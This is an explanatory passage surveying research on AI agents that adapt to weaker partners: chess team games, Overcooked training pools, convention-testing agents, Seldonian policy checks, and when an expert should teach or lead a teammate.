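The *look-ahead agent* considers the opponents' reply to its move and its own team's next move. A coin flip decides who makes each of these moves, so there are four equally likely combinations of players. For each candidate move, the agent simulates all four, uses a strong engine to estimate its team's chance of winning from each resulting position, and averages the estimates. This requires a model of each of the other three players.

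In hand and brain, the look-ahead agent instead compares types of piece. For each type, it averages the chance of winning after each available move, weighted by the probability that Maia would choose that move. Suppose the best knight move gives a 90% chance of winning, but Maia would play it only three times in ten and would otherwise play a knight move that gives 50%. Naming the knight then gives an average chance of 62%. If every rook move gives 70%, the agent names the rook.

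Hamade and colleagues made the *retrained agent* by having teams of Leela and Maia play the two team games, then training Leela further on the results. The agent can learn from these games which positions turn out well when Maia makes some of the decisions. This is the only design that needs training, but Hamade and colleagues consider it the most practical because it is the easiest to modify and generalise. The look-ahead agent is slow because it has to consult several engines before every move.

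### Better in a team, worse alone

The table gives each program's *win-share*, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half, so two equal sides would each score 50%. In the team games, each program partners with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100.

| Program in the strong seat | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
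| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The retrained agent has a version for each team game, and the coin-flip version scored 12.5%. The look-ahead agent's 14.0% is also for its coin-flip version, because the other version names only types of piece.)

All three designs beat Leela in both team games, with standard errors of at most half a point, so chance cannot explain the results. Measured as wins minus losses, their leads range from 10% to 33%, compared with 3.3% for the capability-aware team in checkers. The order of the last two designs in hand and brain is less certain, because Hamade and colleagues elsewhere report 55.0% for the look-ahead agent and 56.0% for the retrained one.

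The heavy defeats in ordinary chess show that the three designs do not win by being stronger than Leela. A 14% win-share corresponds to a rating roughly 300 points below Leela's, and a 0.5% win-share to roughly 900 points below.

Hamade and colleagues tested whether a strong player would do better with Maia simply by being weaker and more like it. They put a second Maia 1100 in the strong seat, and its team lost badly in both games. The program in that seat must therefore still play chess well. Adaptation can make up for a large gap in strength, however, since the tree agent almost never scores against Leela one-on-one but beats it in both team games.

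Hamade and colleagues also had Maia choose every move itself, without a brain. It scored 40% against Leela and Maia, clearly more than the 27.5% it scored with a second Maia as its brain. A brain of equal strength often prevents the hand from playing its first choice without leading it to a better move.

### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

These results do not yet show that the programs help their partners. Each team has a weak player, so a program can gain either by making its own Maia's next decision easier or by making the opposing Maia's harder.

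Suppose the strong program in the earlier example could also set a trap. If the opponents reply correctly, the team has a 70% chance of winning, whoever moves next. Leela always replies correctly, but Maia falls for the trap half the time, and when it does, the team's chance rises to 94%. Averaged over the coin flip, the trap gives the team a 76% chance of winning, which is higher than the exchange gives, even though the trap does nothing to help the program's own partner.

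Hamade and colleagues used a strong engine to estimate how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. They call this reduction the move's *loss*. The table gives the average loss in the coin-flip game, in percentage points.

| Design | The design itself | Opposing Leela | Its partner Maia | Opposing Maia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 1.91 | 1.15 | 3.57 | 4.46 |
| Look-ahead agent | 1.37 | 1.16 | 3.37 | 4.21 |
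| Retrained agent | 1.43 | 1.17 | 3.77 | 4.19 |

Each design plays less accurately than Leela, but the difference in play between its Maia partner and the opposing Maia more than makes up for this. The look-ahead agent's moves lose 0.21 points more than Leela's, while its partner's moves lose 0.84 points less than the opposing Maia's. The two Maias are the same program, so the difference between them comes from the positions they have to play. That difference grows as the team gets closer to winning, because a weak player can then lose more with one bad move.

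Hamade and colleagues distinguish three effects. *Tricking* increases the opposing Maia's loss on the next move. *Helping* reduces the partner's loss on the team's next move. An *indirect* effect appears later, for instance when an early choice leads to an easier kind of game. The effects are hard to compare because the two teams face different positions, so the estimates depend on how the researchers correct for this.

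The look-ahead agent had the strongest immediate effects. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points to its tricks. With its help, its partner lost 1.88 fewer points when Leela made the opponents' reply, but only 0.61 fewer when the opposing Maia did. Hamade and colleagues believe that in the second case the agent was playing for a trick and gave less weight to its partner. They found no beneficial indirect effect for this agent. This makes sense because the agent looks only two moves beyond its own and then relies on a strong engine's evaluation, which assumes strong play.

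The tree agent also tricked and helped, but less. Its indirect effect of 0.56 points was larger than either immediate effect. The retrained agent had a small tricking effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect of 0.37, but it did not measurably help its partner on the next move. An indirect effect can come from positions that suit the partner or from positions that are hard for the opponents, so it is not necessarily cooperation.

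Two restricted versions of the look-ahead agent give the clearest separation between the effects of tricking the opponent and helping the partner. The version that only tricked the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and the version that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. The full agent scored 66.5%, or 16.5 points above an even result. Tricking gains 12.5 points on its own and 9.5 when added to helping, so by this measure it accounts for 58% to 76% of the advantage, and cooperation accounts for the other 24% to 42%.

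The 57.0% is therefore the better guide to how much such an agent could help in a task without opponents, such as tidying an apartment, and it is still a clear gain over Leela. But we can't tell from win-share alone whether a program helps its partner or makes the game harder for weak opponents, and this problem also affects the other two designs.

### Naming a piece the partner can use

A brain can help its hand more directly, by ruling out bad moves. To measure this, Hamade and colleagues compared each move the hand made with the move Maia would have chosen in the same position without a brain.

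On average, only the look-ahead agent improved its hand's moves, by 0.30 points, while Leela's choices made practically no difference. When Leela named a piece that Maia would not have moved, and Maia then found the move Leela had chosen, the team gained several points. But Maia often played a different move with that piece, which was usually worse than the move it would have played on its own.

This is hard to reconcile with the 40% that Maia scored without a brain against Leela and Maia. That score suggests that Leela's guidance helps. Leela may help most in decisive positions, an effect that an average over all moves would hide.

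The tree agent did best in this game, although its choice of piece made its hand's moves 0.22 points worse on average. Its team lost fewer points per move than the opposing team (3.55 versus 3.76) because it faced easier positions. Without a brain, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move in those positions and 3.75 in the opponents' positions.

Part of the tree agent's advantage again comes from tricking the opponents. After the tree agent got its hand to play the agent's preferred move instead of another, the opponents' next move lost an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. The tree agent's advantage thus comes mostly from the positions its moves lead to, for both teams, rather than from protecting its partner against an immediate mistake.

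### Partners the program was not built for

So far, each program has played with the partner it was designed for. Hamade and colleagues also built versions of all three designs for Maia 1900. With Maia 1900 as their partner, these beat Leela in both games, except that the tree agent gained nothing in the coin-flip game.

The researchers then swapped the partners. The agents built for Maia 1900 also beat Leela when partnered with Maia 1100, in both games and with all three designs. The agents built for Maia 1100 did not always succeed with Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these agents deliberately play more bad moves to exploit a weak player, and do worse when a stronger player does not fall for them.

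In the earlier example, if the opposing weak player falls for the trap only one time in ten instead of one in two, the trap's value drops from 76% to about 71%, and the exchange, at 74% or more, becomes the better choice. An agent that overrates the weak players only misses a chance to set a trap. As in the Wall of Fire, an expert that is unsure of the other players' level loses less by guessing too high.

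People of the same rating do not all make the same mistakes, so Hamade and colleagues also used models that imitate individual players. With models of two people rated 1650 and 1950, agents built for the general Maia 1900 usually beat Leela, but by a smaller margin than with the partner they were built for. In a larger test in the coin-flip game, with models of 23 people, the median win-share was 53.3%, and the result was significantly above 50% for 18 of the 23. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5% threshold, so the advantage does carry over to individuals, but it is small compared with the 55.0% to 66.5% that the three designs achieved with Maia 1100.

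The agents failed when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish, which plays in a very different style from Maia. Evidently, an agent can't predict what its partner will find difficult just from knowing that the partner is weak. The look-ahead agent avoids the sacrifice because Maia would miss the follow-up, but another weak player might see the follow-up at once and go wrong after the exchange.

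Skill-compatibility in this form depends on how the partner makes mistakes. A change in the partner's style weakens it more than an 800-point difference in rating does. An expert that knows only its partner's rating or search depth may therefore still choose the wrong moves. In chess, at least, designers can now model a partner's style from little data. The Maia Chess website advertises bots that imitate a player after just 20 games.

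### Tests with people

All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. A person may get tired or lose patience with a partner whose moves look odd. Some later chess programs have played people, but not always as partners. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, for example, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested a human-like engine as an opponent that adjusts to the other player's strength.

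In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with a Maia rated 1500 and could choose on each turn which role to take. Maia did not adapt to them, and many of them were stronger than it was, so the study is mainly evidence about how people treat a weaker partner.

Several players did much the same as the look-ahead agent. One took the role of the brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", and another named pieces with which Maia couldn't lose much. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against opponents rated about the same as the human player. Even so, the players rated their team's cohesion only 2.4 out of 6 on average. Winning raised this score, but not to a high level.

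*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the main idea. An assistant makes one move in a chess game, and the person plays the rest. The assistant can choose the move that is best if perfect play follows, as Stockfish does. It can instead choose the move with the best expected result for a player of this person's rating, as predicted by a model trained on 256 million positions from human games.

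In simulations, the adapted move was better at every rating from 800 to 2400. The difference was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 for those rated 2400, who can follow up Stockfish's moves more reliably.

The simulated assistant could also make several moves in a game. For players rated 800, the adapted moves remained better when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's moves were better once the assistant made more than about 5% of them. A strong engine that moves more often can follow up more of its own difficult moves. The adapted assistant's model is also built for a person who plays every later move, so its error grows as the assistant moves more often.

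Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 chess players for 600 games. Each person took over right after the chosen move and played against a program that imitated people of about the same level. For players rated below 2000, the adapted moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's, by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings. Above 2000 there was no difference.

These figures come from positions in which Narayanan and colleagues' model predicted a difference of at least 20 points. They selected such positions because they would otherwise have needed tens of thousands of games, so the figures do not show how much an adapted move gains in an ordinary position. The model also predicted a difference this large for the strongest players, but it did not appear, so the model seems to underestimate how well these players handle Stockfish's choices.

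The study also does not separate helping the partner from tricking the opponent. The model predicts results between two human-like players, and the opponent was human-like too, so a move could score well because the person could follow it up or because the opponent was likely to answer it badly. In Hamade and colleagues' coin-flip game, most of the look-ahead agent's advantage came from the opponent's mistakes, and the same may be true here.

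A task without an opponent avoids this problem. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which players fight a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to deal with next. As in hand and brain, a program narrows the choice and a person makes it. The program scores every tile from 0 to 1 and leaves only those that score close to the best one, whereas grouping options by type, as in hand and brain, can leave a blunder among them.

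The setting ε controls how close a tile's score must be to the best score for the person to be allowed to choose it. When ε is 0, the person can choose only the best-scoring tile, apart from a small random variation, and when it is 1, they can choose any tile. Straitouri and colleagues looked for the best setting by measuring how well people did with different values, so the program adapts to human players in general but not to each one.

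The study involved 1,600 people and 16,000 games. People given the narrowed choice scored about 30% higher than those playing alone. They also scored over 2% higher than the program playing alone, which itself did much better than unaided people.

It is harder for a team to outperform its stronger member than to improve on its weaker one. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis finding that AI help usually improves people's results, but that the combination does not on average outperform the better of the two alone. The chess team games do not test for this, since the weak player must take part whether or not it adds anything. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated a different kind of team, in which a trained network judges whether Leela or Maia has the advantage in a given position. That team has high potential to outperform both members, but only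 because the network chooses between them. In the coin-flip game, the strong program has to prepare for Maia's move even in positions where Maia is almost certain to get it wrong.

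## Does training with many weak partners remove the need to identify them?

The chess programs were each built for one weak partner, and other methods explicitly estimate a partner's ability. A designer can instead train the expert with a large pool of partners, including weak ones, to learn a policy that scores well on average across the pool. The expert then needs no list of ability levels, but it still has to respond differently to different partners, so the trained network has to infer something about its partner during the game.

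### Why self-play fails with people

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself and gradually favours the actions that earn reward. Carroll and colleagues trained agents this way in their version of *Overcooked*, where players earn points by delivering soup. The copies settled on one way of sharing the work and got no practice with others. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, while people used both. When a person began to fill the bottom pot, the agent waited for that person to deliver a soup from the top one.

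Carroll and colleagues also trained groups of agents together, and these agents failed in similar ways. In a test with 60 people, a third kind of agent, trained with a model that imitated human players, scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the agents trained in groups (p < 0.01). The self-play agents also predicted people's moves poorly, which fits the explanation that they treated each person as a copy of themselves.

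The human model may have helped because the agent learned how people play, or only because the model acted more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. If a wider range of situations is enough, designers don't need human data.

### Adding half-trained partners

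Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get this variety from self-play alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they develop different habits.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners of low, medium and high skill.
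3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The new agent's network has a memory, which lets it react to what its partner has done earlier in the game.

Strouse and colleagues then removed the untrained and half-trained copies from the pool. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

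| Test partner | Full pool | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the weak copies, deliveries fell by 88% with untrained partners and by 56% with the human model. The result with the human model is more informative, because a third of the full pool consists of untrained agents much like those in the test. Varying the network designs recovered 2.3 of the 5.9 deliveries lost with the human model, so some of the benefit probably comes from variety rather than weakness. The test also doesn't separate the effect of untrained copies from that of half-trained ones.

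The method also worked with people. In a study with 114 participants, teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in groups or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred the FCP agent. Removing the weak copies again lowered the score significantly. The human model was built from only a few recorded games per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that human data is generally less useful than a varied pool.

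### Varying both style and skill

Partners in a training pool can differ in skill but still behave in much the same way. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) therefore trained 16 partners with an objective that also rewarded them for acting differently from one another. As in FCP, the pool included copies saved partway through training.

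Their agent, IAD, makes decisions at two levels. A manager network observes the game and chooses one of five or six modes of behaviour, depending on the kitchen. A second network chooses the individual moves for that mode. Without further incentive, all the modes may end up producing the same behaviour, so the second network receives an extra reward:

extra reward = KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )

Here π(a | s, z) gives the probability of each action a in state s under mode z, and π(a | s) is the average over all modes, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each one. KL measures how much these two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. In each training game, the agent plays with a randomly drawn partner, and both networks then learn from the results. The weight of the extra reward falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so soup deliveries gradually matter more.

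The table shows average scores with a separate pool of agents, a model of human players, and real people. HiPT is an earlier two-level method.

| Kitchen | Unfamiliar agents: FCP / IAD | Human model: FCP / IAD | People: HiPT / IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 / 173 | 119 / 149 | 80 / 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 / 141 | 80 / 124 | 136 / 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 / 115 | 79 / 97 | 46 / 60 |
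| Counter Circuit | 51 / 60 | 38 / 44 | 40 / 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 / 44 | 31 / 35 | 20 / 35 |

FCP and IAD trained with the same 16 partners here, so IAD's lead of 14% to 55% comes from how it learns, not from a better pool. This suggests that a varied pool is not enough if the agent cannot respond differently depending on what it observes. But the two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this ability.

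The human results come from 24 people who played with both HiPT and IAD. The scores in the table imply gains of 30% to 75%, although Ahmad and colleagues give a range of 22% to 47% in their text. They did not test FCP with people or train IAD without the weak partners. The scores with unfamiliar agents are averages over beginners, intermediates and experts, so they don't show how well IAD works with the weakest.

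### Partners that can adapt, but only within limits

A saved copy follows one way of working and cannot switch to another. An agent that trains only with such partners learns to follow them, even if a new partner could do something better. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not to others. A *convention* here is a way of doing the task that works only if both agents follow it, such as meeting at a particular landmark. The training has three stages:

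1. Train 30 or 40 agents separately in self-play and pair each with every other. Agents that score similarly with the same partners form a group, which represents one convention.
2. Create limited partners. For each one, choose at least two conventions but not all of them, and train the partner to work with agents from those groups.
3. Train the final agent with both the fixed agents from stage 1 and the limited partners from stage 2.

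The final agent learns to test its partner. In a 20-round game where both players have to choose the same option, it tried other options for three to six rounds before accepting a fixed partner's choice. Agents trained with most other methods settled within one to three rounds.

Suppose the partner's usual option earns 4 points per round and a better one earns 8. Over 20 rounds, an agent that follows the partner from the start earns 80 points. An agent that first tries the better option for three rounds, earning nothing in them, ends with 136 points if the partner then switches and 68 if it doesn't. Trying the better option is worthwhile if the chance that the partner can switch is above 12/68, or about 18%.

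The next table shows the agents' scores as a share of the best possible score with each partner, in versions of the tasks where every convention has a different value. The "unlimited" column comes from an earlier method, SyKLRBR, whose adaptive partners trained with all the fixed agents.

| Task | Test partners | FCP | Adaptive partners, unlimited | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching options | Fixed | 95% | 93% | 86% |
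| | Limited | 39% | 39% | 81% |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 87% | 78% | 97% |
| | Limited | 75% | 53% | 91% |
| Assembling an object | Fixed | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| | Limited | 18% | 3% | 67% |

Neither half-trained copies, which FCP includes, nor adaptive partners without limits are evidently a substitute for limited partners. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the low scores in the assembly task to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit to a plan. The methods build their pools differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the limits. In a separate experiment, however, adding limited partners to the pool improved the results substantially until their number was moderately large.

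The advantage is less consistent with hand-written partners that none of the methods had trained with. With these partners, ConventionPlay led FCP by 40 points in the assembly task and 15 in the landmark task, but by only 2 in the matching game. The limited partners are also competent at the conventions they know, so they resemble a colleague with a narrow repertoire more than a beginner. Sriraman and colleagues did not test the method with people.

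ConventionPlay doesn't remove the need to identify partners, since it trains the agent to identify them. During training, the part of the network that estimates future rewards also has to predict which partner the agent is playing with.

### Doing the whole job alone

If a partner contributes nothing, the best response may be to ignore it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tests with unfamiliar partners, includes cooking scenarios in which the partner never moves. The agent has to recognise this and carry out every step itself. In a cramped kitchen, the partner also blocks one of the supply points, so the agent has to use the others.

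The FCP agent probably learned something similar, since it delivered 8.6 soups per game with untrained partners. Agapiou and colleagues' scores provide little evidence about which training method works best here, because their agents received no intermediate rewards for steps such as filling a pot and scored very low in the cooking tasks.

Working alone is a good remedy only if one agent can do every step and the partner does not get in the way. In the Forced kitchen, the partner has the ingredients and plates on its side, while the agent has the pots and the delivery point, so neither can serve a soup alone. The partner puts down an item only when the counter between them is clear, so the agent must keep clearing it.

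With an active partner, yielding can be better than taking over. In one scenario, a half-trained cook fills the pot in the cramped kitchen. An agent that tried to do everything would block the pot, so it should mostly plate and deliver the soup, helping with the tomatoes only occasionally. In a long, narrow kitchen, another cook relies on others to move out of its way, so the agents have to step into alcoves to let it pass.

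### Is a half-trained network like a human beginner?

FCP uses half-trained networks as stand-ins for less skilled people, but the two can make different mistakes. A half-trained network has not yet learned which actions earn the most reward, while a person may understand the task but react slowly or prefer another way of doing it.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the self-play agents in the pool all make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still choose tomatoes. The FCP agent has never trained with such a partner and spoils the person's soup. Adding more half-trained copies of these self-play agents would probably not help, because they learn from the same rewards.

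People also adapt to an agent during a game, as they did in the ring-shaped kitchen, but a saved copy no longer learns. Chess programs designed for one kind of weak player likewise failed with a partner that was weak in a different way.

People do somewhat resemble the partners in the FCP pool. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved, which also happens in the pool but is unusual for fully trained self-play agents. The FCP agent also did better with people than an agent trained on an imitation of them, so the partners in the pool need not make exactly the mistakes people make. The pool may only need to be broad enough to stop the agent from relying on one response. But the average score of the 114 participants does not show whether the method worked for the least skilled. A more direct test would compare beginners' mistakes with those of the saved copies, then measure the agent's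 score separately for each level of human skill.

Training can vary the environment as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent in many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and environments, and reports better results than earlier methods, including FCP, in tests with 73 people.

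### Average and worst-case performance

These methods maximise the average score over the training pool. A designer who wants to protect the team from the worst partner would maximise the lowest score instead:

average: max over π of the mean of J(π, π′)

worst case: max over π of the minimum of J(π, π′)

Here J(π, π′) is the expected score when the expert follows policy π and its partner follows π′, a policy from the pool. Suppose nine of ten partners are capable and one is weak. Policy A scores 100 with each capable partner and 0 with the weak one, while policy B scores 85 with everyone. Training for the average score favours A, which averages 90 to B's 85, even though A scores nothing with the weak partner. B has the higher average only if more than 15% of the partners are weak.

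The mix of partners in the training pool affects what the agent learns. Sriraman and colleagues showed this with a pool in which some conventions were much more common than others. Training on each convention equally often raised the score by up to 40% in a test where all conventions were equally common.

Maximising an agent's lowest score across partners can make it too cautious. In the Wall of Fire, an expert trained this way would never enter the fire, because a novice would turn back, and it would miss the coins even with a capable partner. The lowest score is also uninformative if success is impossible with one partner, because every policy then does equally badly. Comparing each score with the best possible score for the same partner, as in the ConventionPlay table, avoids this problem.

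### A guarantee based on recorded games

Neither a good average nor a varied pool guarantees that an agent will avoid harm. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, propose a way to check policies before using them. In a Seldonian method, the designer defines unacceptable behaviour and limits the probability that the method returns a policy that behaves this way. The designer also supplies recorded games, several candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. The method then works as follows:

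1. Use one part of the recordings to find the type that best explains each teammate's actions and to learn how the game responds to actions.
2. Use the other part to estimate how each candidate would have behaved. A recorded game counts more if the candidate would have been more likely to choose the recorded actions.
3. Calculate a cautious lower limit for each candidate's expected score on the chosen measure, such as how often the teammates agree or how much reward they earn.
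4. Reject every candidate whose lower limit is below the required minimum. Return the remaining candidate with the highest expected reward, or "No Solution" if none remains.

The permitted chance of error, δ, was 15% in a simple coordination game and 5% in both a two-player version of blackjack and a food-collecting task. To keep the total chance of error within δ, the method divides δ among the candidates. With four candidates and a δ of 5%, the test for each one can have an error chance of at most 1.25%.

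Identifying the teammates' types makes this method more efficient, but the guarantee holds even if the types are wrong. The estimates remain correct on average as long as the designer knows which policy the agent followed in each recorded game. A version that did not use the types was also reliable, but only because it rarely returned a policy.

In the coordination game, choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward without any check gave an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of cases. The checked method never chose one. In the two larger tasks, it needed around 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned policies. Zorzi and colleagues also tried a less strict calculation of the lower limit, which needs fewer games but assumes the estimates roughly follow a bell curve. With very little data, this version occasionally approved an unacceptable policy in blackjack.

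The guarantee concerns expected behaviour, so a policy can pass even if it does serious harm in a few games. It also assumes that teammates will behave as they did in the recordings and will not adapt to the agent's new policy. A partner who learns, gets tired or comes from a different group can break this assumption.

Suppose the designer of an expert for the Wall of Fire allows an average of at most six moves onto fire tiles per episode. An oblivious expert makes five such moves with capable partners, so it could pass a test based on recordings of those partners. With a novice, it would make ten, and the guarantee would not apply.

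## When should the expert teach or lead instead of fitting in?

An expert that only fits in can do no better than its partner's current behaviour allows. The capability-aware expert in the tunnel scored 4 points with a novice, while two experts scored 90. In the payoff matrix from Stone and colleagues, the team can earn at most 25 points a round while the partner keeps playing b0, although 40 are available.

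The expert can raise this limit only if its actions change what the partner does later. It can *teach*, by giving the partner information that improves its choices, or *lead*, by making moves that draw better responses. Both usually lose points at first. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teaching as an action whose later benefit has to be weighed against what is lost by explaining instead of acting.

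### A lever only the teacher can pull

*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) introduced the lever game with a story about two robots. An old robot, which nobody can reprogram, collects cans from two beaches and always returns to the one with the better average so far. A new robot can also reach a third, busier beach, and it knows how many cans to expect at all three. The robots take turns and see each other's results. The new robot collects the most cans at the third beach, but if it visits one of the other two, the old robot learns more about what that beach yields.

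In each round of the game, the teacher pulls a lever first and then the learner pulls one. Both want the highest total payoff. Only the teacher can pull the top lever, which has the highest average payoff. The learner can pull only the other two, the good lever and the poor lever. The teacher knows every lever's average payoff and how many rounds are left. The learner tries any untried lever first, then compares its levers' average payoffs so far, counting the teacher's pulls as well as its own.

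Stone and Kraus prove three results that hold whatever the payoffs are:

- The teacher should never pull the poor lever.
- It should not pull the good lever if the learner is about to do so anyway. The learner will produce the same information itself, and the teacher can use the time to earn more from the top lever.
- It should not teach while the learner still has an untried lever.

Teaching can therefore pay only if the learner has tried both of its levers and currently prefers the poor one. Suppose one round is left and each lever pays either 1 or 0. Call the chances of a payoff p\* for the top lever, p₁ for the good one and p₂ for the poor one. A demonstration is then worthwhile if a single success would change the learner's choice and

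p\* − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂)

The left side is what the teacher gives up by not pulling the top lever. The right side is the chance that the demonstration succeeds, multiplied by what the learner gains from switching.

In another example from Stone and Kraus, the levers yield 10, 9 and 5 points on average. Without a demonstration, the last round is worth 10 + 5 = 15 points on average. Demonstrating the 9-point lever raises that to more than 16, because the teacher gives up 1 point and the learner has a better than even chance of switching levers and gaining 4.

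### A case with two rounds left

*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) gives a case in which teaching is worthwhile with two rounds left but not with one. The chance of a reward is 0.5 for the best lever, 0.4 for the good one and 0.16 for the poor one. The learner has seen the good lever give a reward once in three pulls and the poor one twice in five, so it wrongly prefers the poor lever.

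Teaching in the last round would give up 0.1 for an expected gain of 0.096, so the teacher pulls the top lever. The best choice in the round before is still an open question.

**If the expert pulls the top lever**, the learner pulls the poor one, and the round is worth 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. The poor lever fails 84% of the time, and a failure lowers its record to two successes in six pulls, level with the good lever. The published algorithm resolves ties in favour of the poor lever, so the last round is also worth 0.66, for a total of 1.32.

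**If it pulls the good lever**, it earns 0.4 on average, and there are two possibilities:

- The lever pays (40%). Its record improves to two in four, and the learner pulls it too, for another 0.4. If it pays again, the learner keeps to it and the last round is worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If it fails, the levers tie and the last round is worth 0.66. Together this comes to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 1.156.
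- The lever fails (60%). Its record drops to one in four, and the learner pulls the poor lever in both rounds. This comes to 0.16 + 0.66 = 0.82.

The total is 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.156 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 1.3544, so teaching is better by about 0.03.

This small advantage depends on the rule for ties. If the learner chose the good lever after a tie, not teaching would be worth 1.52 and teaching only 1.41, because one failure of the poor lever would usually make the learner switch without the teacher giving up any reward. The example also shows that an honest demonstration can mislead, since the good lever fails six times out of ten and then looks worse than before.

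Having more rounds left can make teaching less attractive. With these payoffs, the teacher should teach with two rounds left and with five or more, at least up to 16, but not with three or four. In another example, the good and poor levers are almost equally good and the learner slightly prefers the poor one. The teacher should teach in the last round because doing so gives up almost nothing. It should not teach with two rounds left, because the learner's next pull of the poor lever will fail more than 90% of the time, and that failure will correct the learner's mistake.

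When each lever yields one of two rewards, such as 1 or 0, the teacher can find the best action by working backwards from the last round. Computing time grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of rounds. In these calculations, not teaching was generally the best choice in at least 90% of possible situations. This figure weights likely and unlikely situations equally, so it does not measure how often a teacher would teach in practice.

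When the payoffs follow a bell curve instead, Stone and Kraus have an exact solution only for the last round. For longer games they tested three rules of thumb, none of which was consistently best: never teach, teach whenever the learner prefers the poor lever, and teach whenever teaching would be worthwhile if only one round were left.

With more levers, the teacher sometimes has to prevent a bad choice while the learner is still choosing well. In one of the later paper's examples, the learner has a third lever that succeeds only once in 10,000 pulls but has succeeded in 7 of its 24 pulls so far. The learner currently prefers its best lever, but one failure with it would make the learner switch to the third. The teacher's best action is to demonstrate the learner's second-best lever, because a success would give the learner a better alternative.

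### Leading a partner that responds to recent moves

In the lever game, the learner lacks information about the levers. In the version of the payoff matrix game that Stone and colleagues analysed in 2009, the partner instead knows all the payoffs and expects the expert to repeat its previous move. Both players move at the same time in each round, and the partner plays its best response to that previous move.

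| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expert plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Expert plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts at a0 and b0. The expert can play a2 immediately, which earns nothing for one round because the partner is still responding to a0. The partner then switches to b2. Alternatively, the expert can play a1 first, which earns 10, and the partner responds with b1. The expert then plays a2, which earns 33 against b1, and the partner switches to b2.

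| Round | Stay at a0 | Jump to a2 | Go through a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 33 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | 75 | 80 | 83 |

The gradual route takes one round longer to reach 40 but earns 3 more points. Both routes are ahead of staying put from the third round on, and their lead grows by 15 points with each later round.

The calculation changes if the partner might never respond. Suppose the expert tries the gradual route and returns to a0 if the partner is still playing b0 in the second round. A failed attempt loses 40 points, and a successful one gains 15n − 37 points when n rounds are left. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 13% with 20 rounds left, or above 26% with 10 rounds left.

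Detours like this are common when players have many actions. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random matrices of each of several sizes and checked whether a gradual route was ever better than a jump. The gradual route was better from at least one starting point in 44 of the matrices with three actions per player and in 928 of those with ten.

### Partners with longer memories or random moves

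If the partner remembers only the last move, the best route never needs more rounds than the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer, because a route that returns to an earlier action could skip the steps in between. A program can therefore find the best route quickly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of actions.

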